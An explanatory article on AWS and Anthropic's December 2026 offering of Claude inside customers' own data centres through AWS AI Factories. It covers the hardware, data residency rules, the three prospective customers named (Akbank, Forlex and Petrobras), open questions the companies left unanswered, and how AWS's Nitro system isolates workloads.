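# Claude on customers' own premises through AWS AI Factories

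## What did AWS and Anthropic announce in December 2026?

In the first days of December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that Anthropic's Claude models can run inside a customer's own data centre, on equipment that AWS installs and operates. They made the announcement at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Until then, organisations had to send their text to somebody else's data centre to use Claude.

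AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Amazon dates the start of AWS to 2006. Anthropic is an American AI company, and Claude is its family of large language models, which take in text, code or images and write text in reply. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and AWS sells access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its service for calling AI models from Anthropic and other makers.

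### Weights, inference and the cloud

A trained language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. After that, the weights stay fixed. To answer a prompt, the computer converts it into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, needs the weights in the memory of the chips that do the calculations, because every new fragment takes another pass through the model.

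Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers accept this and publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, subject to a licence. Anthropic instead keeps Claude closed, which means it sells use of the model but does not release the weights.

Developers keep model weights private partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and a rival who obtained the weights would get the result for nothing. A developer that runs inference itself, or through a partner it trusts, can also watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a faulty version. If the weights leak, it can do none of this for the leaked copy, and whoever holds that copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. As a result, a business cannot ordinarily deploy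 a proprietary model independently, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

That is why customers have reached Claude through a cloud. AWS groups its data centres by area into Regions, each serving many customers at once; in late 2024 Amazon counted 34 of them. A customer's program sends a prompt over the network to a Region, where machines carry out the inference and send back the answer. AWS customers had two ways to do this. With Bedrock, AWS operates the inference. With a second service, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates it, and AWS handles the login, permissions and billing. Customers could also use Claude through Anthropic directly or through Google. All these routes send the prompt outside the customer's premises. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claude on-premises* that this often ruled out Claude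 for banks, public authorities and others whose data may not leave their premises.

The alternative to a Region is to run the software on-premises, meaning in a building that the customer controls. A company that runs its payroll system on-premises typically also owns the servers, employs the people who maintain them and decides when to install a new version. With a Region, it does none of these things. The December offering is between the two but closer to a Region. The machines are in the customer's building, but AWS supplies and runs them, and Anthropic's weights remain closed.

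### What the companies said

In December 2026, customers became able to run Claude on AWS AI Factories. An AI Factory is a dedicated set of AWS chips, networking, storage and services in a customer's data centre. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings sovereign AI on-prem with new AI Factories* (2025) reported their launch on 2 December 2025, a year before Claude was added.

Amazon's official announcement, *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), says that AWS now offers Claude in AI Factories through Bedrock, so inference happens "inside customers' own data centers for the first time". Developers call the model through the same Bedrock interfaces they would use in an AWS Region. The companies also introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a preview service for long-running Claude agents. It runs in AWS's cloud, not on the customer's site.

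"For the first time" is a claim about Claude, not about closed models in general. AWS's product page for AI Factories also lists OpenAI's models on the same terms, with customers reaching both through Bedrock and inference running "entirely within your own data center". The phrase also does not establish that any customer was already running Claude on its own site at the time of the announcement. Amazon describes three organisations, the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal-technology company Forlex and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras, as "looking to bring Claude on-premises", which expresses interest. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) goes further and calls Akbank an early adopter that "is using" Claude on-premises for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is the safer guide, because Amazon had every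 reason to announce a working installation if it had one.

The offering includes four model families: Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Claude Fable. Fable is the most capable, but access to it is restricted. Wheatley reports that it is available "in a limited number of regions", while Cornelißen writes that access depends on the country. These may be two different restrictions. An AI Factory stays linked to a parent AWS Region for management, so a limit by Region could depend on which Region that is, whereas a limit by country would depend on where the customer's building is. A buyer who wants Fable would have to ask whether it is available to them.

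Amazon says that Anthropic, which has held firmly on to its weights, agreed to the arrangement because AWS meets the security requirements that Anthropic set. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Amazon gave Nitro v7, the new version of the AWS hardware that isolates customers' workloads, as one reason. Сизов also sees a commercial motive. He writes that businesses have been taking up open models that they can run on their own hardware, and that AI Factories let Anthropic into large, heavily regulated data centres that a closed model could not otherwise enter. Anthropic has not given this as a reason, but it fits the market that the two companies describe.

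Amazon says that customers provide "the physical space and power", and the AWS product page lists "a data center and power" as the requirements. TechRadar's *Amazon is testing out private on-premises 'AI Factories'* described the same division of labour when AWS introduced the product. Wheatley, writing for the trade site SiliconANGLE, says instead that customers only have to "provide the physical data center hardware", which AWS will then deploy and manage. Read literally, this means that the customer buys the servers and the AI chips, but it looks like a slip, because the same article says a paragraph later that customers contribute facilities, power and network connectivity. The difference matters because the chips are a very large part of the cost of such an installation, and a customer who had bought the machines would expect much more control over them. Customers still have to supply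 a lot. Business Quarter mentions cooling as well as electricity, and a hall full of AI chips needs far more of both than an ordinary server room.

### The date

Amazon published its announcement at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, 2 December 2026. Wheatley's article followed 35 seconds later, which suggests that AWS had briefed reporters beforehand and agreed a release time with them. Later that day, Albertson (2026) also treated the offering as "today's news" in *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*.

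EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) is timestamped 14:58 UTC on Tuesday 1 December, about 23 hours before Amazon's page, and gives 1 December as the day of the announcement. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) looked into the conflicting dates and found both in TechCrunch's report, which has 1 December in its web address and 2 December in its dateline. The report's text says the companies made the announcement on Tuesday, and KBY Technologies settled on 1 December.

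The news became public on 1 December, and Amazon published its official text on 2 December. It is not clear why the first reports ran a day earlier. An early briefing at the conference or a mistake over the release time would explain it.

### What the companies left out

Neither company has published a price. AWS tells interested customers on its product page to contact their AWS account team, and Cornelißen, who also drew on Anthropic's page "Run Claude on premises via AWS AI Factories", found no public figure either. An AI Factory customer pays for equipment, its operation and the use of Claude, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how AWS splits the bill or what minimum commitment it asks for. KBY Technologies doubts that the arrangement would suit a small organisation, though it notes that AWS has not said so. The doubt seems reasonable, since AWS advertises the product as scaling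 to thousands of chips.

There is no list of countries where the service will be available. Business Quarter reports that the availability of individual models will vary by geography, a wider caveat than the one about Fable. KBY Technologies found no information about the United Kingdom or the European Union. The three named organisations are in Türkiye and Brazil, which shows where AWS has found interest but gives little indication of where it can deliver.

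Amazon also does not say whether on-premises Claude is in preview or generally available, though it labels Claude Managed Agents a preview. Its wording ("now delivers", "are available") suggests that customers can order today. But the label usually determines what support and guarantees a cloud customer gets, so a buyer would want it in writing.

AWS says on its product page only that AI Factories are "deployed fast", but Business Quarter reports an AWS estimate of three to six months from when the customer hands over a suitable, finished data centre. The time depends on the configuration and the supply of components. On that estimate, a customer whose data centre was ready on the day of Amazon's announcement could expect a working installation between early March and early June 2027. A customer that still had to arrange power and cooling would wait longer. An organisation that already has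 an AI Factory might get Claude sooner, but AWS has given no date for that case.

Anthropic's page fills few of these gaps. According to Cornelißen, it describes a running AI Factory as connected to the AWS services the customer already uses, and it adds chipmakers, trading firms and public authorities to the intended customers. Neither Anthropic nor AWS describes a version that works without an outside connection.

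Cornelißen also found nothing on who holds the model weights. This is the most striking omission, because if the chips that compute Claude's answers stand in the customer's building, a working copy of the weights, in some protected form, has to be there too. Cornelißen notes that nobody claims the customer owns that copy or may take it away. The terms for leaving are just as unclear. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask AWS in writing, among other things, what happens to the data and the hardware when the contract ends.

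## How does Claude run inside a customer's data centre?

AWS had been selling AI Factories for a year before it offered Claude on them. AWS (2025) announced the product on 2 December 2025 for governments and companies that already had data centre space and electricity but would otherwise spend years building an AI installation. AI Factories were modelled on a much bigger project, an "AI Zone" that AWS was building in Saudi Arabia for the AI company HUMAIN, with up to 150,000 AI chips according to Amazon. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented AI Factories as a way to offer the same thing to more customers, according to an engineer's notes in Classmethod's *I researched AWS AI Factory #AWSreInvent*.

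In 2026, AWS and the chipmaker Nvidia also announced AI factories for the US government, with 100,000 Nvidia chips for classified work, ExecutiveBiz reported. Those chips will run on "secure AWS infrastructure", so they may not be in the government's own buildings. The industry uses "AI factory" loosely for almost any large AI data centre.

### What AWS installs and what the customer supplies

The main equipment is the accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI models. Customers can have AWS's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or a mixture. AWS lists two generations of Trainium and four Nvidia systems in its FAQ, including systems built on the B300 and GB300 chips. It still calls those two "upcoming" on its product page, so a buyer would have to check whether they are available. AWS has not said which chips run Claude in an AI Factory, or how many each model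 needs.

The network between the chips is nearly as important as the chips. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the system splits the weights across several chips, which must exchange results for every fragment of text they produce. One Trainium3 UltraServer, a group of servers that works as a single machine, links up to 144 chips, according to SiliconANGLE. AWS also installs ordinary servers for the customer's other programs.

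For storage, the customer gets disks for individual servers, a fast shared file system and S3 Express One Zone, a version of AWS's S3 storage service. The location of the databases is less clear. Amazon lists databases among the things an AI Factory provides, but the two that AWS names in the FAQ, DynamoDB and Aurora, run in the parent Region, and the AI Factory reaches them over AWS's network. AWS also treats ordinary S3 as a service of the Region. A customer whose data must stay in the building therefore cannot assume that every service in its AWS console keeps data there.

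Besides Bedrock, the software includes SageMaker, a service for training and adapting models. AWS says it works with the makers of closed models to test each one before offering it in an AI Factory.

AWS will install an AI Factory in a building the customer owns or in space it rents in a shared data centre. The rental option could help many organisations, because most companies lack the power and liquid cooling for large-scale AI, according to the technology analyst firm theCUBE Research. But in a rented hall, a third company's staff look after the building.

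### "Like a private AWS Region"

AWS has described the product this way since the launch. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* quotes Garman telling the 2025 conference that AI Factories "operate like a private AWS region". This fairly describes what it is like to use one. Developers get the same tools and interfaces as in a Region, and they don't compete with strangers for the chips. The customer can also share the installation with organisations it trusts, such as several agencies of one government, and each keeps its own accounts and permissions.

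The comparison is misleading about how AWS builds an AI Factory, which is more like a private extension of a Region. An ordinary Region has several Availability Zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and each can keep running if another fails. An AI Factory appears in the customer's AWS account alongside the Availability Zones of its parent Region, and the customer reaches it through that Region's console. If the building loses power, Claude stops running there, and a customer that is not allowed to send its data to the Region cannot move the work elsewhere unless it has a second AI Factory.

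### From site survey to expansion

A deployment starts with the customer's AWS account team. AWS assesses the site and works with the customer to prepare the data centre and decide which chips and services to install. They also plan enough space and power for later additions. AWS has not published the requirements a site must meet, such as the electrical load per rack or the type of cooling, so an organisation cannot tell from public documents whether its data centre would qualify.

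The customer then hands the finished data centre over to AWS, and installation takes an estimated three to six months. AWS does not explain what the handover involves, for example whether the customer's staff may still enter the hall freely. It is also unclear who does the physical work. Larry Carvalho, a consultant at RobustCloud, told TechTarget that AWS would need "boots on the ground" to install and maintain the machines. AWS has partners who can install Outposts, its smaller racks for customers' premises, but Carvalho thought some customers would prefer Amazon to do the job itself. AWS did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

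AWS then links the installation to the parent Region over its own global network. It also sets up a private connection point in the same building, where the customer plugs in its internal network, so an employee's request can reach the AI Factory without crossing the public internet. AWS has not published how much capacity the link to the Region needs, whether a backup link is required, or who pays for the cable.

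Before using such an installation, a buyer would normally test whether it meets the contract. AWS has published nothing about this testing. Amazon promises "predictable latency and throughput", meaning steady response times and a steady volume of work, but gives no figures for either. A customer would have to write its own targets into the contract, such as how quickly Claude should start to answer when a thousand employees are using it. Once the installation is ready, the customer's administrator chooses which AWS accounts may use it.

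AWS handles daily operation. It says Nitro, its system for isolating workloads, can install firmware updates while the machines keep running. Other maintenance may be more disruptive. Under its general service terms, AWS may apply patches and upgrades and has to make only "reasonable efforts" to give notice of scheduled work. It doesn't have to give notice of emergency work. Many banks forbid changes to important systems at the end of the financial year. An AI Factory customer's own contract would determine whether it could make AWS wait until January.

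AWS documents repair less than any other step. Its usual service level agreements, which are promises about how much of the time a service will be available, also cover services in an AI Factory. But AWS does not say how soon a technician would arrive, whether it keeps spare parts on site, or what it does with a broken disk that held customer data. Customers can add newer generations of chips through an addendum to their pricing agreement and reserve part of the capacity for particular work.

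### One request, from login to reply

Suppose a bank has an AI Factory, and an employee asks Claude to summarise a loan file, using a program the bank wrote. The file is in the bank's own document store. AWS has not published the exact route such a request takes, so parts of this example are based on how Bedrock works in a Region.

The employee logs in to the bank's program with the bank's own login system, and nothing has to leave the building. To prove to AWS that it may use Claude, the program then signs its request with AWS credentials, and AWS's Identity and Access Management system (IAM) checks the signature and the permissions. According to AWS's documentation, each Region has its own copy of IAM for these checks, and the copies in all commercial Regions receive their settings from one central system in Virginia. AWS does not say whether an AI Factory also has its own copy. If it does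 not, the parent Region makes the check, and details such as the account and the time of the request leave the site. The loan file would not have to leave, because IAM can check a signature without the full text of the request.

Next, the program sends Bedrock the name of a Claude model, an instruction and the text of the loan file. If the bank has configured the program correctly, the request should travel over the bank's network to the connection point and into the AI Factory, all in the same building. According to Anthropic's documentation, programs call Bedrock at a network address that contains the name of a Region, and an AI Factory uses the addresses of its parent Region. AWS says that Bedrock's endpoints, which receive the requests, "can operate within" the AI Factory, but this doesn't guarantee that they always do. If someone at the bank mistakenly sent the request to Bedrock in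 the Region, Claude would still answer and the employee would notice nothing, but the loan file would have left the building. AWS has tools for blocking unwanted connections, and the bank would be wise to test them with a harmless document first.

Inside the AI Factory, Bedrock passes the text to accelerators that hold the chosen model's weights, and the accelerators produce the summary fragment by fragment. Amazon says that all of this happens on machines in the customer's data centre, where Amazon staff cannot read the text.

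The summary returns to the program by the same route and appears on the employee's screen. The bank decides what happens to it next. The summary stays in the building if the program saves it in the bank's document store, but goes to the Region if the program saves it in ordinary S3, which AWS names as an example of a service that takes data out of the AI Factory. Some technical information may also leave, since AWS has to maintain the machines and presumably measure usage for the bill. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask which logs and measurements leave the site and where they go. AWS has not published this information.

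### Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the chat interface

Employees can also use Anthropic's own applications with the on-site models. Claude Code helps programmers by reading and editing files and running commands on their computers. Claude Cowork does similar work with office documents, and the chat interface answers questions. *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, a Czech news report by Dolejš, says that customers can set all three to call Claude through Bedrock, with inference running in the AI Factory.

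That setting moves the inference on site, but the applications do more than inference. Claude Code edits files and runs tests on the developer's computer, so this should work as before. Web searches and connections to outside email services have to go out to the internet.

Other features normally run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes a platform, operated by Anthropic, that offers code execution and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. It says this platform was the first to give AWS customers the full set of features, which implies that Bedrock had lacked some of them. Neither Anthropic nor AWS has published a list of the features that work in an AI Factory.

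The chat interface needs the most careful checking, because Anthropic normally hosts the website and stores the conversations. If the bank's employees used the on-site models but their chat history still went to Anthropic, the loan details would leave the building. The companies say Anthropic does not see customers' data, so they have probably arranged it differently, but they have not explained where the history and uploaded files go.

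Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which run in AWS's cloud, would not suit a bank that has to keep everything on site. According to Dolejš, Bedrock stores an agent's memory and session history, while its tools and the code it runs stay in the customer's AWS account. Most of what a customer keeps in an AWS account is physically in AWS's buildings. The bank could instead write its own agent, a program that calls the on-site Claude repeatedly and carries out each step on the bank's machines.

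### Can it work without a link to AWS?

Cornelißen found no description of a fully disconnected AI Factory, and AWS's FAQ suggests the link to the parent Region is part of the design.

AWS's descriptions of AI Factories as separate and isolated do not rule out a connection to the outside. In the launch notice, AWS promises "complete separation and operating independence", but the same sentence says that AI Factories integrate with other AWS services. On its security blog, AWS calls them "physically isolated", which means that their machines are separate from other customers' machines. Amazon also said at the launch that AWS had built AI Factories for government work up to Top Secret, which agencies keep off the public internet. An AI Factory for such work could perhaps use one of AWS's separate Regions for classified US government work as its parent, in which case it would be cut off from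 the internet but still connected to AWS.

A short break in the link, such as a cut cable, might be less of a problem, because the weights and the chips are in the building and Claude could in principle go on answering. The weak point is the permission check. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, if the central part of IAM fails, existing users can still log in, although administrators may be unable to change permissions. The local copies in the Regions make this possible. If an AI Factory also has a copy, the bank's employees might not notice the break, but if it has to check each request with the Region, Claude would stop answering soon after the link failed. The bank could test this by disconnecting the link before it accepts the installation. Unless AWS documents otherwise, customers should plan on needing the connection.

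### Who works on the site

Only AWS personnel may operate the equipment and services of an AI Factory, according to the FAQ, even though the machines are in the bank's building. The bank's engineers look after the power and cooling, and its administrators decide which employees may use Claude.

Some customers, especially governments, will want a say in who these AWS staff are. AWS offers to enforce requirements on the nationality or security clearance of "local personnel", and Cornelißen reports that the customer and AWS agree on these requirements for the Claude offering too. AWS does not say that it will accept every request. In a small country, it may have few employees with the required nationality and clearance, so repairs could take longer.

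The word "local" also leaves a gap, because a rule about on-site staff might not cover an engineer who connects from another country. Cloud companies do much of their maintenance remotely. KBY Technologies suggests asking AWS which of its staff can enter the data centre or reach the system remotely, and how it records each access.

The customer will also need rules for visits. Many secure data centres require an escort for outside technicians. If a bank applies that rule to AWS's staff and a network switch fails at three in the morning, the technician can't go in until someone from the bank arrives.

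## Which customers is the offering for?

An organisation that orders an AI Factory waits months for it, hands over part of its data centre and lets AWS run the machines, whereas a company that uses Claude through an AWS Region can start the same day. A buyer therefore needs a good reason to want Claude in its own building, and Amazon names three. Some organisations have data that must stay on-premises. Some have already paid for data centre space and power that they could use for AI. AI computing capacity is also scarce because demand has surged.

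Only customers who must keep their data on-premises need on-site inference. For customers with spare space or trouble getting chips, the reasons are money and capacity, and an AWS Region could often do the same work.

### How far may the data travel?

Some residency rules require data to stay within a large area such as the European Union, some within one country, and the strictest within one building. An AWS Region can satisfy a rule about a large area, or about one country if AWS has a Region there that runs the right models. It can't satisfy a rule that data must stay in the customer's own building.

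Many regulated organisations can meet their needs with Claude in an AWS Region. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes data residency (where the provider stores prompts and answers) from inference residency (where Claude processes them). Customers can restrict both to Europe, the United States, Canada or parts of Asia-Pacific, including Japan, India and Australia, and in Europe they can choose a particular country. Anthropic's examples include the European Parliament, which used Claude on Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents more accessible, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages $1.7 trillion.

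The three organisations that Amazon names as interested in on-site Claude are all from Türkiye or Brazil, neither of which is on Anthropic's list. Cornelißen points out that none is European. Amazon chose these examples, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the offering matters most where no AWS Region is guaranteed to keep both the data and the inference in the country.

It also matters who made the rule, because a company can change its own policy but not the law. KBY Technologies gives the example of the United Kingdom, where data protection law sets conditions for sending personal data abroad but doesn't require it to stay in the country. Many regulated firms and public bodies there still keep their most sensitive data on their premises, under stricter rules that they set themselves or agreed to in contracts.

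### Spare power and scarce chips

A company with an empty, powered hall and no residency rule could put an AI Factory in the hall, or it could use Claude in a Region and rent the hall to somebody else. Without a published price, an outsider can't work out which is cheaper.

At the 2025 launch, AWS promised that AI Factories would speed up AI projects "by months or years compared to building independently". That time saving is relative to buying and assembling the machines alone, so it doesn't apply to a customer who is free to use a Region and has nothing to build. AWS also promised access to leading models without a separate contract with each maker, but Bedrock offers much the same convenience in a Region.

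The shortage of chips is a better reason. Customers of a Region share its accelerators, and at busy times they may get slow answers or none. A customer with an AI Factory doesn't compete with other customers for its accelerators. But AWS also sells reserved capacity in its Regions, and it has to obtain the chips for an AI Factory first, so the shortage can delay an AI Factory too.

Dedicated chips can also sit idle for much of the week. According to Anthropic, its global endpoints send each request to whichever Region has room, while regional endpoints keep the data in one area and may cost more. A customer that must keep everything on site can use only its own chips. If a bank's employees used Claude ten hours a day, five days a week, its chips would be in use for at most 50 of the week's 168 hours, but the bank would still need enough of them for its busiest hour. It could run less urgent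 work at night, such as checking old loan files, or share the machines with other organisations.

### Akbank

Akbank, a private-sector Turkish bank, has the clearest legal reason of the three. It wants to use Claude for customer requests and risk management. It may find other uses too, since in June 2026 it opened an AI centre, AI Hub, to spread AI use across the bank and its partners, according to Donanım Günlüğü's *Akbank, Yapay Zekâ Merkezi AI Hub’ı Hayata Geçirdi* (2026).

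Article 25 of a regulation from Türkiye's banking regulator, the BRSA, requires banks to keep their "primary" and "secondary" systems in the country. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data residency obligation in Regulation on Information Systems*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted data residency obligation in Turkish Regulation on Information Systems* defines primary systems as the infrastructure, hardware, software and data that a bank uses to do its banking and to record how it meets its legal obligations, and secondary systems as the backups that take over in an interruption. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists banks among the organisations with this duty.

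If a bank uses a cloud service for primary or secondary systems, the rule also requires the provider's systems and their backups to be in Türkiye, according to Mondaq's *New Regulation on Bank IT Systems and Electronic Banking Services*.

The regulation only concerns which country the systems are in, so Akbank could also comply by running Claude in a data centre elsewhere in Türkiye instead of its own building. However, the regulation also limits how banks share hardware. Mondaq describes two permitted kinds of cloud for these systems. In one, the hardware and software serve a single bank. In the other, a "community cloud", several organisations under BRSA supervision share the physical machines, each with its own allocated part, and the bank needs the regulator's approval. An ordinary AWS Region seems to fit neither description because it serves a mixture of customers, so the problem would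 remain even if AWS opened one in Istanbul. An AI Factory reserved for Akbank fits the single-bank model well.

The rule would cover only some of what Akbank might do with Claude. A program that reads customers' accounts and answers their requests very probably belongs to the primary systems, but one that drafts advertisements probably doesn't. Mondaq's *Long Awaited Regulation on Information Systems of Banks and Electronic Banking Services* notes that the regulation doesn't make clear whether banks may use cloud services for testing and development. Akbank might therefore have been able to try Claude in a foreign Region, with invented customer data, before committing to anything.

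A provision about foreign connections could cause more trouble for an AI Factory. According to the law firm Çakmak's *Regulation on Banks' Information Systems and Electronic Banking Services*, banks must be able to operate without approval from a system abroad, and to keep serving customers from their systems in Türkiye if they lose contact with foreign networks. The only exceptions are payment and messaging systems that have to communicate with other countries. An AI Factory depends on a parent Region, and AWS has not said whether permissions are checked on site or in that Region. If Akbank's parent Region is outside Türkiye and checks every request, Claude would need approval from abroad each time. Akbank could perhaps still comply if its staff always remained able to do the same work without Claude.

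The bank also needs suitable contract terms. According to Chambers, financial institutions that outsource must assess the risks of giving a supplier access, plan how they would leave, and have contracts that make subcontractors as liable as the supplier. AWS has not published its terms for leaving an AI Factory, so Akbank would have to negotiate them. Gün + Partners' *Turkey's New Data Storage and Transfer Requirements for Banks* says that when a bank chooses security products and critical information systems, an important criterion is whether the supplier makes them in Türkiye or has a research and development centre there, which is awkward for an American supplier.

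Wheatley reports that Akbank already runs Claude on site, while Amazon's wording suggests that the bank only plans to. A statement from Akbank helps to settle the question. In the South Korean report *AWS·앤트로픽, 협력 확대…고객 자체 데이터센터서 '클로드' 구동 지원* (메트로신문, 2026), Gökhan Gökçay, a senior executive at the bank, says that Claude on AWS in its data centre will create great value in handling customer requests and managing risk. Gökçay also calls AI Factories an opportunity to build the sovereign infrastructure that Türkiye needs, although an American company would operate it.

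Wheatley describes the same two uses in the present tense, probably mistaking a plan for a working system. A report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026), also lists Akbank among Claude's users but doesn't say where the bank runs it, so Akbank could be using Claude in the cloud for work that the residency rule doesn't cover. Gökçay uses the future tense and Amazon writes "looking to", so Akbank very likely did not yet have Claude running on site in early December 2026.

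### Forlex

Forlex makes AI software for legal work. According to Cornelißen, Forlex, like Akbank and Petrobras, says it is interested in the offering because of data residency and confidentiality requirements. Yet it already spends heavily on public clouds. In August 2026 it added $45 million to its AWS commitment, bringing the total to $77 million (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Forlex mais que dobra contrato com AWS*). Three months later its owner, Forward Intelligence, signed a $56.8 million contract with Google Cloud to expand an AI platform for companies and governments (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Dona da Forlex fecha contrato de US$ 56,8 milhões com Google Cloud*).

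Forlex would be unlikely to sign such contracts if the law kept it out of the cloud. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, doesn't keep Forlex out either, since it lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions. Forlex's problem is more likely to be with particular clients. Lawyers must keep their clients' affairs confidential, and a government department may refuse to let its case files leave a certain building. Forlex would need on-site Claude to win that work, even if the rest of its work can run in a Region.

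If this is right, which clients an AI Factory can serve depends on whose building it is in. A ministry that wants its files to stay in its own data centre would have to host the AI Factory itself rather than use machines at Forlex's site. Clients who only want their files to stay in Brazil, on machines that outsiders don't use, could share one installation in a rented data hall.

A Brazilian Region might also satisfy some of them. AWS offers Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, in South American Regions, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude Platform into AWS accounts*. But a customer can call a service in one Region while the inference happens in another, and Brazil isn't on Anthropic's residency list, which suggests that Forlex couldn't count on local inference.

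### Petrobras

Petrobras is Brazil's state-controlled oil and gas company. Cornelißen reports why it wants Claude on site, but not what it would use Claude for. An oil company has many secrets to keep from competitors, such as seismic surveys, estimates of how much oil a field holds, and bids for exploration rights. Little of this is personal data, so a data protection law would hardly apply. Petrobras more probably wants to protect trade secrets, and the Brazilian state, as the controlling shareholder, may have its own reasons for caution. Company policy therefore seems a likelier constraint than data protection law, although Brazil may have special rules for the oil industry or for state-controlled companies that also apply.

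If so, Petrobras's managers could later decide that reserved machines in a Brazilian Region are safe enough for seismic data, and the company would no longer need an AI Factory. Akbank doesn't have that choice, because its managers can't make an exception to Article 25.

### One installation for several organisations

A customer that can't keep a whole AI Factory busy may share it with organisations it trusts. Amazon suggests government agencies, research institutions and partners in a regulated industry. For instance, an interior ministry could host the machines while the tax office and the courts call Claude through their own AWS accounts. If these bodies were busy at different hours, fewer chips would sit idle. A small agency could also use Claude without its own data centre.

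But only the host keeps its data in its own building. When the tax office sends a tax return to the ministry's AI Factory, the return stays in the country but leaves the tax office's premises. A shared installation therefore suits members that must keep their data in the country, but is a poor fit for those that must keep it in their own building. The members also have to agree on how to split the bill and whose requests go first when the machines are full.

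Regulators may restrict which organisations can share an AI Factory. Akbank would need the BRSA's approval to let other banks use its AI Factory, because sharing it would turn it into a community cloud. According to Mondaq, the BRSA can also change which organisations take part. The provision covers only organisations that the BRSA supervises, so it would not let Akbank bring in a hospital or a ministry.

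### How many organisations will buy one?

AWS has not published a minimum number of chips or a minimum contract length. KBY Technologies concludes that the service is for customers with "sovereignty rules and a large budget". Forlex, one interested company, already has a $77 million commitment with AWS, but nothing shows that any of it would pay for an AI Factory.

SiliconANGLE's *AWS CEO Matt Garman declares a new era* (2025) describes the Trainium3 UltraServer as filling two racks, so a small installation might fit in an ordinary server room with enough power and cooling. However, AWS might not send staff to run such a small site.

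Garman, AWS's chief executive, expected few buyers from the start. In the same article he says that "99.999% of customers will never purchase an AI factory", which, taken literally, leaves ten buyers for every million customers. SiliconANGLE's analyst agreed that only nation states, the US government and other sensitive agencies, and a handful of the largest global companies needed one. The analyst had spent a year talking to technology chiefs at the hundred biggest American companies, and had concluded that they were held back by security, data quality and the work of joining immature tools together, rather than by a shortage of chips. A company with those problems would still have them after AWS installed an AI Factory.

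The forecast is a year old, and AI Factories have become more attractive since then because they now offer Claude. Claude and OpenAI's models together should attract the banks, health organisations and public bodies that Sabah names as likely users. The analyst was also thinking of "full-blown AI campuses" like Project Rainier, which AWS built with Anthropic using 500,000 Trainium2 chips. A bank that wants help with customer requests needs a far smaller installation.

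There is little later evidence about demand. Akbank and Forlex are not among the world's largest companies, so AWS has found interest outside the group the analyst described. But these are prospective customers, and Garman's figure could still be right even if all three organisations placed an order. AWS has not said how many AI Factories it has sold.

The offering doesn't suit most organisations. KBY Technologies calls it "an irrelevance" for everyone outside the minority that needs it. Cornelißen says it is wrong for anyone without room for a cluster of AI chips, although a few may be able to rent space. A company that needs Claude next month can't wait the three to six months that installation takes. An organisation that is allowed to use a European or American Region can call Claude there without hosting anything.

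Small organisations with strict rules are in a harder position. A law firm with forty lawyers may have promised its clients that their files will never leave the office, but it would use little of an AI Factory's capacity and probably couldn't afford one. A shared installation elsewhere would break the promise. The firm would have to do without Claude for those files, or run a smaller open-weight model on its own machine.

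## Who can read the prompts and answers, and how is misuse caught?

Amazon says model providers have no access to the text a customer sends to Claude in an AI Factory, such as a bank's loan file, and that neither AWS nor the providers train models on it. Anthropic lacks access partly because AWS, according to Anthropic, is the processor of inference data on Bedrock. AWS runs the machines, so its claim that its own staff can't read the data depends on Nitro.

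A company that can't read any prompts can't see when somebody is using Claude to plan a cyberattack. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts to the Fable family, its strongest generally available models, remain available for 30 days so they can be checked.

### How Nitro works

On an ordinary shared server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines for different customers. A full operating system usually runs beside the hypervisor and handles the network, the disks and maintenance. An administrator with full rights on that operating system can copy the memory of any virtual machine, including the documents and passwords in it. An attacker who steals the administrator's login can do the same.

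AWS designed Nitro to work without that operating system. AWS moved networking and storage onto separate cards, which are small computers with their own processors and memory. When a program saves a file or sends a message, a card handles the operation and can encrypt the data as it passes through. The encryption keys stay on the card, where programs on the main processor can't access them.

The hypervisor then does little except allocate memory and processor time and keep the virtual machines apart. AWS left out almost everything else, including a command line, so an administrator has nothing to log in to. AWS's staff maintain the machine by sending it commands from a fixed list, for example to restart it or install new firmware. Nitro checks who sent each command and logs the command. AWS says none of these commands gives its staff access to a customer's data.

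Encryption protects the loan file on the disk and on the network, but the accelerator has to decrypt the file to process it. While Claude writes the summary, the bank therefore relies on nobody being able to get into the machine.

The last element is attestation, proof of what software is running. When a machine starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a long number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key. A second computer compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and can withhold a decryption key if the two differ. Attestation shows which program is running, but somebody has to inspect the program to know that it's harmless. AWS writes the software for both Nitro and Bedrock, so a bank with a valid fingerprint would still need AWS or an auditor to tell it what that software does.

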